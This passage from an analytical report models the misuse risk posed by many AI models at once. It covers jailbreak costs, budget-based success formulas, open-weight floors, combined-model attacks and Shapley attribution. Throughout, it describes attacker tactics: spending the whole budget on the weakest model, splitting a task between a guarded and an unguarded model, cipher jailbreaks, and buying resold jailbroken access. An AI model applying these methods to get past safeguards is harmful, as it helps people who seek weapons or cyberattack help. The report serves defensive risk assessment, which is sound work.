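"Over $14,200" means that random search through these building blocks would probably cost at least that much on average. Some attackers would get lucky and spend less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about 7 percent would succeed within $1,000.

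The figure is best read as one common limit, because it is identical in all 12 cases where no attack succeeded, and attempts on different models are unlikely to cost exactly the same. It does not show how much it costs to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or that the two are equally hard to break. Breaking either model by random search could cost far more, or there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find. A different kind of attack could cost far less.

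### From cost to probability

The ecosystem success probability depends on the adversary's budget, B, so a cost has to be converted into a chance of success within that budget. If a model costs c dollars to break on average, and each dollar has the same small chance of success, that chance is 1/c. The chance that B dollars all fail is (1 − 1/c)^B, which is very close to e^(−B/c). Therefore:

P(success within budget B) = 1 − e^(−B/c)

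A budget equal to the average cost gives a 63 percent chance of success, and three times the average cost gives 95 percent.

If the adversary spends B₁ on one model, B₂ on another and so on, and the searches are independent, the exponents add:

P(success on at least one model) = 1 − e^(−(B₁/c₁ + B₂/c₂ + …))

The table applies this to an adversary with $300 who wants a universal jailbreak for chemical requests:

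| How the $300 is spent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All on Grok 4.5 | 95% |
| All on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% |
| Half on each of those two | 86% |
| A quarter on each of the four models | up to 63% |
| All on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2% |

Moving a dollar from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Grok 4.5 always helps an attacker, because it buys a 1 in 102 chance of success instead of a 1 in 307 chance. Under this formula, an attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the model that is cheapest to attack, and adding more resistant models can only hurt an attacker who spends money on them. An attacker who doesn't know the costs does worse, but anyone can look up a public ranking.

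For biology, an attacker who spends the same $300 has at most about a 2 percent chance of success, however they divide it among the four models. This limit applies only to random search with these attacks.

One weakness of the formula is that the chance of success per dollar may fall as the search goes on, because repeated failure suggests that the model resists this kind of attack. An adversary should then switch models after a while, even if the first one looked cheapest. Switching helps less when the models share vulnerabilities.

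Analysts also rarely know c precisely, and using an average can mislead them. Suppose a model is equally likely to cost $50 or $500 to break. An adversary with $100 has an 86 percent chance of breaking it if the cost is $50 and an 18 percent chance if it is $500, or 52 percent overall. Putting the average cost of $275 into the formula gives only 30 percent. It is better to calculate the probability for each plausible cost and then average the probabilities.

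### Measuring cost in hours, attempts or computation

#### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. This is probably the same comparison as the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported.

More recent results are also measured in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours.

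GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI may have fixed the particular jailbreaks that the institute found, but they are still good evidence that "over $14,200" shouldn't be read as the cost for a skilled team.

They are weaker evidence about outsiders, because the institute's testers had extensive inside access. OpenAI says it provided prototypes of its biology safeguards for testing, along with versions of the model with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. Gleave estimates in The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Inside access could explain much of the gap between hours and weeks, although the two figures come from different teams with different methods.

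Measuring effort in hours also leaves out the work that software does in that time. In another test described by The Star, the institute's software sent thousands of automated prompts before the model complied. An equally skilled attacker without such software, or with an account that the provider closes after 50 prompts, would need much longer.

#### Attempts

Counting attempts avoids assumptions about prices and wages, and the counts can be used directly in the repeated-attempt formulas. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results this way for attackers who adapt over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Its success rate is therefore one minus ASR@N, so a curve of that rate against n can be used directly in an ecosystem estimate. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production,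 so the curve probably overstates an attacker's chances against the deployed product.

Gray Swan tested 54 models, including recent ones that FAR.AI's July tests don't cover, to measure the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts to succeed once with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 with Gemini 4 Neon. The real averages for a given goal could be much higher, because requests vary in difficulty.

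These two models differ about fourfold, whereas FAR.AI's costs differ more than a hundredfold. This doesn't show that the gap between developers has narrowed, because Gray Swan counts a break on one attempt, while FAR.AI requires a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain. A modest difference in single-attempt success can become a very large difference in the cost of finding such a jailbreak. For example, if a jailbreak must work on more than 70 percent of requests and a model's safeguards limit every attack to 70 percent, no attack qualifies, although single attempts usually work.

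#### Computation

Some attackers use a program to develop attacks on their own hardware before sending anything to the target. The provider's prices and the number of attempts on the target both leave out that work, so computation is the better unit for it. Computation also suits open-weight models, which people can attack without paying a provider. But it doesn't measure human effort, and a skilled person may need hardly any computation.

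#### Combining the units

For an adversary who can buy all of these, the costs add up:

total cost = attempts × price per attempt + hours × wage + computation + accounts × price per account

Six hours of expert work at an assumed wage of $100 an hour costs $600, more than any first-success cost for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains where attacks succeeded. Labour can therefore be an attacker's largest cost, and FAR.AI's figures don't include it.

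Many adversaries, however, can't exchange one resource for another. A novice with $5,000 may be unable to hire a jailbreak expert without attracting attention, while a state laboratory may have experts but want to avoid leaving thousands of suspicious prompts in a provider's records. For such adversaries, it is better to express the budget as separate limits, such as $500, ten hours and three accounts, and work out which runs out first.

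### What the dollar figures leave out

FAR.AI's cost figures don't cover attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are more expensive to run. This omission matters least for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are cheap to break anyway. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are of little use for estimating a patient attacker's costs, because such an attacker would probably adapt to the model's replies.

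The costs also apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the building blocks, the test requests and a judge to recognize success. For someone who would have to build all this, the $102 is only the final expense. Timm and colleagues accept that, for attackers without the toolkit, their figures measure relative difficulty, not actual prices. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the blocks for some working attacks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. An attacker who wants answers to only five requests also doesn't need to test an attack on 103.

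Skill lowers the cost considerably. The expert's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each attack cost the same to test, the average cost per jailbreak would fall from $58 to about $5 on Grok 4.5 and from $278 to about $11 on Gemini. The real figures would be somewhat higher because more of the expert's attacks reached the longer tests. At those prices, the expert's time accounts for nearly all of the cost.

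#### One answer or a universal jailbreak

Gleave suggests that the field may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, because some adversaries need only a narrow one, which could reveal a key step in making a complicated weapon. He adds that finding a separate jailbreak for every question is generally much harder, which deters many attackers.

FAR.AI's results without a jailbreak show how little effort an attacker may need to get a single answer. The researchers sent each request to each model ten times and counted it as answered if any response passed the judge. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, including seven of the 36 about radiological and nuclear threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the 180 requests written to be plainly harmful.

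Isolated cases could be mistakes by the judge, which had ten chances to make one on every request, but seven of 36 is harder to explain that way. An adversary with one of those seven goals needed no jailbreak on Grok 4.5, only a little persistence, so $136 would greatly overstate their cost in that domain. The cost in an estimate has to match the goal, T. The estimate should use the cost of a universal jailbreak for someone with a long project and many questions, and the cost of a single answer for someone missing a single fact.

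#### Bans and detection

FAR.AI's dollar figures don't account for the risk of getting caught. On Grok 4.5, about one random attack in 16 was universal in at least one domain, and the first stage tested each attack on 40 harmful requests across the five domains. Finding one universal jailbreak therefore took more than 600 harmful requests on average. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it took more than 2,200. An attacker interested in one domain could send fewer requests per attack, but a provider that monitors for repeated harmful requests could still see many of them.

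Suppose a provider bans an account after 1 percent of harmful requests. An attacker who sends 600 harmful requests would lose about six accounts. Replacing them would only be an inconvenience if accounts were free, but a $50 deposit on each would add $300, about five times the average API cost of a jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Gleave considers bans weak at present because attackers can get new accounts cheaply through resellers. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would raise the cost of replacing accounts without requiring users to identify themselves.

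Detection can also stop an attacker completely, which a dollar figure doesn't capture. A person who fears arrest may give up after one warning, however much money they have left. For hosted models, an estimate may be more realistic if it limits the number of attempts as well as the budget, using the ban formula given earlier.

#### Buying a jailbreak

All these figures measure the effort of finding a jailbreak, and only one person has to find it. In August 2026, security researchers found that a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok (Todd, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*). The service has a public price list and appears in ordinary search results.

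A customer of such a service pays only the subscription price for as long as the jailbreak keeps working, regardless of the search cost or their own skill at jailbreaking. The c in the formula should therefore be the adversary's cost of finding a jailbreak, copying one or buying access, whichever is lowest. A high search cost still helps defenders, because it reduces the number of people who can supply a jailbreak and makes each patch harder to get around. But it raises the cost for everyone else only if nobody who finds a jailbreak shares or sells it.

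## Deciding which models count, and what each one adds

An ecosystem estimate has to leave out models that can't do the attacker's task, however easy they are to jailbreak. In one experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, researchers gave 130 hacking tasks to several models that are now old. Two open-weight models from Mistral responded 99 percent of the time, but the larger one wrote a working script for only 11 percent of the tasks, and the smaller one for 2 percent. A red team that counted refusals would have reported an attack success rate near 100 percent for both.

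### Indexing the estimate by capability

The chance that model i gives adequate help with a task at difficulty level ℓ has two parts:

pᵢ(ℓ) = jᵢ × uᵢ(ℓ)

Here jᵢ is the chance that the model's safeguards fail, and uᵢ(ℓ) is the chance that the answer is then good enough. For each level, the analyst calculates pᵢ(ℓ) for every model and combines the results using the methods already described. A model whose uᵢ(ℓ) is close to zero drops out of the calculation at that level.

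Suppose an old model complies with 90 percent of misuse attempts and a new hosted model complies with 2 percent. If both can do a basic task reliably, an adversary who tries both has a 90 to 92 percent chance of success. On an advanced task that only the new model can do, the chance is 2 percent. Any single figure for the pair would be badly wrong for at least one of the tasks.

Some published tests already sort tasks by difficulty. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 cyber tasks at four levels. The easiest suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest typically need ten or more years in the field. Only eight tasks are at the top level, so one extra success raises a model's success rate at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

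A model's level also depends on the domain, as the scores in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show. The report is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two closed American models, which CAISI tested with their outer safeguards switched off.

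| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 clearly belongs in an estimate of misuse risk when the attacker needs graduate-level science answers, but it counts for much less when the attacker needs advanced exploits. A single capability score would hide this difference.

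### How much capability a jailbroken model keeps

A benchmark score overstates u if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. This loss is usually called the jailbreak tax, after *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Harmful answers are hard to check for correctness, so the researchers set up models to refuse harmless questions with easily checked answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They then used jailbreaks to get past those refusals and found that many of the jailbreaks made the answers less useful.

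By May 2026, jailbreaks only slightly reduced the capabilities of the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent when set to think for as long as possible. The difference is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers.

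With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of Opus 4.5 without one on four of the five tests. Anthropic released the two models about ten weeks apart, so for this kind of question, the performance lost to jailbreaking set an attacker back by roughly ten weeks of model progress.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the drop was 12.0 percent on a test that mostly requires recall and 21.8 percent on the test that requires the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a task where the model acts as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40 percent. The 7.7 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to long autonomous tasks such as a cyberattack.

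A skilled attacker can also choose which of the 28 jailbreaks to use, so an average over all of them doesn't describe the risk from that attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, got 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent. Complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52 to 92 percent of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got through.

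An analyst should take j and u from the same jailbreak. If a cipher gets through 90 percent of the time (j) and leaves a model able to do 60 percent of the tasks (u), p is 54 percent. Multiplying the cipher's 90 percent by the accuracy the model keeps under a gentler jailbreak would give p for an attack that doesn't exist.

These results come from one developer's models and from harmless questions with a fixed set of answers, which probably makes the tax look smaller than it would be for open-ended work. CAISI got a less worrying result with GLM-5.2, where the best of 30 public jailbreaks tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers to malicious cyber requests. Some of that reduction may have been partial refusal rather than lost ability.

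### Capability also affects how easily a model breaks

Stronger models tend to be harder to jailbreak and more useful once jailbroken. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attacking models' safeguards so that those models would take part. They then used four attacks that imitate human persuasion, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

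For a fixed target, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

log-odds of success = a + b × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

The researchers fitted a and b separately for each target and converted the capability scores to log-odds too. Attack success rates were high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and fell quickly once the target was more capable.

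As tasks get harder, fewer models can do them, and those that can are usually harder to break, so the ecosystem success probability should fall faster than the number of capable models. The attack success rate measured on a hosted model also goes out of date even if its provider changes nothing, because each new open-weight model gives adversaries a better automated attacker.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than the trend predicts for their capability, but their successors weren't, so safety training matters too. The trend also doesn't cover reusable jailbreak texts, like the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attackers of any ability can copy.

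### The floor that open-weight models set

For an open-weight model, an analyst should usually set j close to 1. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain, after about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

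FAR.AI ran those attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service. A person who downloads the model can also remove its refusals altogether, so a good red-team result for an open-weight model can mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests, even under a public jailbreak, but CAISI treats those results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 also never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits as an agent.

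The next version's safeguards appear to be weaker still. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The exact bypass rate matters little, though, because users can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards anyway.

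Setting j to 1 doesn't set p to 1, because the model must still be able to do the task. The resulting p is a floor on the ecosystem success probability, so for tasks well within the ability of the best open-weight model, that probability is close to 1 regardless of the hosted models.

The floor varies between people because the largest models need expensive hardware, which an adversary has to own or rent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings). For somebody limited to a home computer, the floor may therefore be several months lower.

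### How high the floor is now

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index limited to cyber tasks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the gap in days on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two government institutes use their own tests.

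| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
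| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |

The gap was probably between three and seven months in late 2026, and wider for cyber than for general ability. Some of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in early November, and that lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The choice of tests also affects how capable a model appears. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. Public benchmarks may therefore make the floor look higher than it is. However, UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

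An overall gap can also be misleading for a particular goal. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

A gap in months becomes useful once an analyst turns it into a list of tasks. In one of UK AISI's tests, models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from seven months earlier and typically stalled after step 11, so the floor in July 2026 was somewhere between that step and finishing the attack. The floor has risen since then. An October report from Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000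 each.

#### What hosted models' safeguards protect

Below the floor, hosted models' safeguards don't change the ecosystem success probability much, though they may still deter people who can't or won't run an open-weight model. Above the floor, those safeguards are the main obstacle to an adversary, so the main input to the estimate is how hard it is to break each hosted model's safeguards.

Jailbreaking a hosted model is usually still worthwhile for a skilled attacker who wants the most capable help. On average, the capability lost to jailbreaking Opus 4.6 was equivalent to about ten weeks of progress, less than most estimates of the gap between hosted and open-weight models. But an attacker whose only working jailbreak removes a third of the model's ability may do better with an open-weight model. Open-weight models may also be cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated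 networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The protection is temporary, because a later open-weight model will probably reach the same level, but a few months of it can be valuable. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits by itself, was available within about five months. Until then, the set of models most adversaries could reach, M, contained no unguarded model with that ability.

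### Models that succeed only together

Combining models' separate success rates misses attacks that need more than one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, an adversary has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly doesn't. The adversary gives the strong model the difficult but harmless part of a task and the weak model the easy but harmful part, and so doesn't need to jailbreak the strong model.

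One test used 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Working alone, Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none of them. The table shows how four weaker open-weight models did, using the better of two ways of working alone for each.

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
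| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The measured success rate for an adversary with both Llama 2 70B and Opus was about 13 times the union bound of 3.3 percent. The bound doesn't apply because it covers only successes that were possible with one of the models alone.

The researchers tested whether splitting the task was enough by itself. Llama 2 70B still succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time when it did both parts, so the gain came from adding the second model. Image models showed the same pattern. Neither model alone succeeded more than 2 percent of the time at producing explicit images in unusual settings, but together they succeeded 30 percent of the time.

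These results are dated, since the language models are from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus, one of the models they tested, to write the coding tasks, and GPT-4 to judge the code. The gains varied widely, and pairing Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Haiku did no better than using Mixtral alone. But the largest jump is far too big for judging errors to explain easily, and success rates mostly rose when either model was stronger.

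*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a more lasting kind of combination, in which an adversary trains an unguarded model on a guarded model's answers to harmless questions, and the unguarded model keeps the added ability. The attack raises u for a model whose j is already close to 1, so a guarded model can raise the floor even if it passes every red-team test.

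An analyst can include combinations by treating a pair of models as an extra entry in M, with a success rate measured in a joint test. Twenty models make 190 pairs, which is too many for most testers to cover. The pairs that matter most combine a capable guarded model with a capable unguarded one, so testers could sensibly start with the two or three most capable models of each kind. Without joint tests, the combined estimate is only a lower limit for tasks that people can divide between models.

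### Marginal contribution and its trap

To see what one model adds, an analyst can calculate the ecosystem success probability with and without it:

marginal contribution of model i = P(all models) − P(all models except i)

Model i's marginal contribution is the share of requests in an outcome matrix that model i answers and no other model does. If the models are independent, this equals pᵢ, the probability that model i answers, multiplied by the probability that all the others refuse. Model i's marginal contribution is therefore zero if any other model answers every request.

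A model's marginal contribution can mislead when two models can both do a task and both always end up complying with the adversary. Removing either one doesn't reduce the risk, because the adversary uses the other. Each therefore has a marginal contribution of zero, although together they account for all the risk, and someone who looked at each model separately would conclude that neither is a problem.

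The Shapley value avoids this. If the models arrive one at a time, each adds some risk to what the earlier ones already pose, and a model's Shapley value is the risk it adds, averaged over all possible orders. This is simple to calculate from an outcome matrix. In each order, the credit for a request goes to the first model to arrive that answers it. If k models answer the request, each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/k of the credit.

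Suppose two open-weight models, A and B, both answer the same 100 requests, and a hosted model, C, answers ten of them. A and B split the credit for 90 requests, and all three share the credit for the other ten. A's value is 90/2 + 10/3 = 48.3.

| Model | Requests answered | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (open-weight) | 100 | 0 points | 48.3 points |
| B (open-weight) | 100 | 0 points | 48.3 points |
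| C (hosted) | 10 | 0 points | 3.3 points |

Apart from rounding, the Shapley values add up to the 100 percent risk, while the marginal contributions add up to zero. The split, like everything else in the estimate, depends on how hard the tasks are. If C answers 10 of 100 harder requests and A and B answer none, C's marginal contribution and Shapley value are both 10 points.

Removal has the opposite fault when models work only in combination. Removing Claude 3 Opus from its pairing with Llama 2 70B lowers the success rate from 42.7 to 3.3 percent, a drop of 39.4 points. Removing Llama 2 70B lowers it to zero, a drop of 42.7 points. The two contributions add up to 82.1 points, nearly twice the pair's success rate. Shapley values split the 42.7 points into 23.0 for Llama and 19.7 for Opus, which assigns almost half of the risk to a model that never gave a harmful answer.

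That is a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a model disappeared. In the first example, A's value is 48.3 points, yet withdrawing A would not lower the risk. The split also depends on what counts as a separate model. If B's developer published four near-copies of B, A's credit for a request that C can't answer would fall from a half to a sixth, so it is better to group such copies.

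The useful calculation for a decision removes together all the models the decision would affect. A company deciding about one release removes only that model. A government considering a rule for all open-weight developers should remove or alter all their models together.

### The argument that others already offer this

Developers and their critics disagree about how much weight to give a model's marginal contribution to risk. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* cites Bommasani and colleagues (2023) and Kapoor and colleagues (2024) as arguing that evaluators should judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. The argument is sound for a single release when several unguarded models can already do the same tasks. The release then gives an adversary almost nothing new, and blocking it would lose its benefits without preventing misuse.

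Those benefits are disputed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls the claim overstated. He says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can, and that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

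The argument that a release adds little risk when similar models are already available can be weaker than it looks, for at least two reasons. First, if a new open-weight model is more capable than all the others, it can do some tasks that no other model does without safeguards. Second, an open-weight release is permanent, so copies remain even if a provider later fixes or withdraws the hosted model that made the release look harmless. The calculation should therefore cover both the models available on release day and those likely to be available over the next few years.

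Developers of closed models have made a similar argument in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they require for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment on stricter terms. OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

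The main objection is that every developer can use this excuse at once. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding against each. One developer then releases a version with no working safeguards, which raises the ecosystem success probability to 100 percent. The other two now have marginal contributions of zero, so both relax their safeguards. This adds no risk at first, but if the first developer later repairs its hosted model, the probability stays at 100 percent. It would have fallen to 3 percent or less if the other two had kept their safeguards.

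Each developer's reasoning is correct as long as the others' behaviour stays fixed, but it doesn't stay fixed when they all use the same excuse. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival partly solves this, because two companies can't both keep weakening their safeguards to nothing while meeting it. But the condition doesn't give anyone a reason to fix the weakest model.

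The frameworks also treat other companies' models mainly as a reason to relax safeguards. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* notes that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on attacks against the company's own model and don't mention attacks that combine it with someone else's. This is inconsistent, because if a rival's unguarded model can reduce a company's contribution to the risk, it can also increase that contribution, as Llama 2 70B did for Claude 3 Opus.

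Government reviews can leave a similar gap. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it did not cover open-weight models as of August 2026. Such reviews can reduce the risk from tasks above the floor but can't lower the floor itself, so they can affect fewer tasks each time a new open-weight model catches up with the reviewed ones.

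## A complete estimate with invented numbers

Every input in this example is invented. An adversary can reach four hosted models, A, B, C and D, all of which can do the requested tasks. The developers guard weakly against half of the harmful requests and strongly against the other half. Within each half, all requests are equally difficult. Attempts are independent, no provider bans anyone, and the judge makes no mistakes.

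| Model | Invented chance per attempt, weakly guarded | Invented chance per attempt, strongly guarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| C | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| D | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |

The average one-shot ASR across the models is just under 1 percent. Someone who tries each model once has a 3.8 percent chance of succeeding at least once, almost four times that average.

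### Twenty attempts at each model

The adversary has one goal and makes 20 attempts at each model, or 80 in total. For a weakly guarded request, model A holds through all 20 attempts with probability 0.99^20, or 81.8 percent. The other entries come from the same calculation. Multiplying down each column gives the chance that all four models hold:

| | Weakly guarded | Strongly guarded |
|---|---|---|
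| A holds | 81.8% | 100% |
| B holds | 92.3% | 100% |
| C holds | 29.0% | 96.1% |
| D holds | 96.1% | 100% |
| All four hold | 21.0% | 96.1% |
| At least one gives help | 79.0% | 3.9% |

Averaging the two halves gives an ecosystem success probability of 41 percent. Multiplying is valid here because the separate columns account for the models' shared weakness.

The 41 percent figure applies to an adversary whose goal is equally likely to fall in either half. Once the goal is known, the chance is 3.9 percent for the strongly guarded requests and 79 percent for the rest. The 3.9 percent figure is the right one for a defender who worries mainly about the strongly guarded requests, and all of it comes from model C.

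### What the averages get wrong

Suppose a report gives only each model's average success rate per attempt. Putting those averages into the formula for independent attempts gives:

1 − 0.995^20 × 0.998^20 × 0.969^20 × 0.999^20 = 55 percent

This estimate is 13 points too high. About eight points come from applying one average rate to 20 attempts, which ignores the requests that never or rarely succeed. Measuring each model's ASR@20 directly would avoid that error. The four rates would be 9.1, 3.9, 37.5 and 2.0 percent, and combining them as if the models were independent gives 46 percent. The remaining five points come from assuming independence when all four models are weak on the same half of the requests.

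The true answer must also lie between 37.5 percent, the ASR@20 for C alone, and 52.4 percent, the sum of the four models' ASR@20 figures. The 55 percent estimate is above that range, so an analyst who had measured ASR@20 could reject it without an outcome matrix.

### Concentrating on the weakest model

An adversary who knows that C is the weakest can make all 80 attempts there. The chance of success rises to 99 percent on weakly guarded requests and 15 percent on strongly guarded ones, for an average of 57 percent.

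A defender should plan for 57 percent if adversaries can find out which model is weakest, for instance from a public ranking. The relative difference is largest for the strongly guarded requests, where concentrating on C makes success nearly four times as likely.

The choice of strategy also affects how much a defender gains by removing or repairing a model:

| Change | 20 attempts at each remaining model | 80 attempts at the weakest remaining model |
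|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 57.0% |
| Remove A | 39.1% | 57.0% |
| Remove B | 40.6% | 57.0% |
| Remove D | 41.0% | 57.0% |
| Remove C | 13.7% | 27.6% |
| Repair C to A's standard | 20.3% | 27.6% |

Removing C cuts the first figure to 14 percent partly because the adversary gives up the 20 attempts that would have gone to C. An adversary who instead moves all 80 attempts to A, the next weakest model, still has a 28 percent chance of success. Making C as resistant as A works just as well against that adversary as removing C. Improving C further doesn't lower the adversary's chance unless A improves too.

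Removing B lowers the risk by less than one percentage point because B's safeguards usually work. Without those safeguards, the ecosystem success probability would be 100 percent.

### If the zeros come from clean tests

The example treats the zeros for A, B and D as known, but in practice they would be test results. If each model had passed 300 independent trials on strongly guarded requests, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 18 percent for each model.

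Adding C's known 3.9 percent raises the limit for strongly guarded requests to 21 percent, more than five times the original estimate. The average over both halves rises from 41 to 50 percent.

### Adding an open-weight model

The next case adds an open-weight model, E, which complies with every request. E can do 95 percent of an easier set of tasks and none of a harder set. These figures are invented too. The hosted models can do both sets and have the same success rates as before, with 20 attempts at each.

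| Models within reach | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hosted models | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Hosted models and E | 97% | 41% | 69% |
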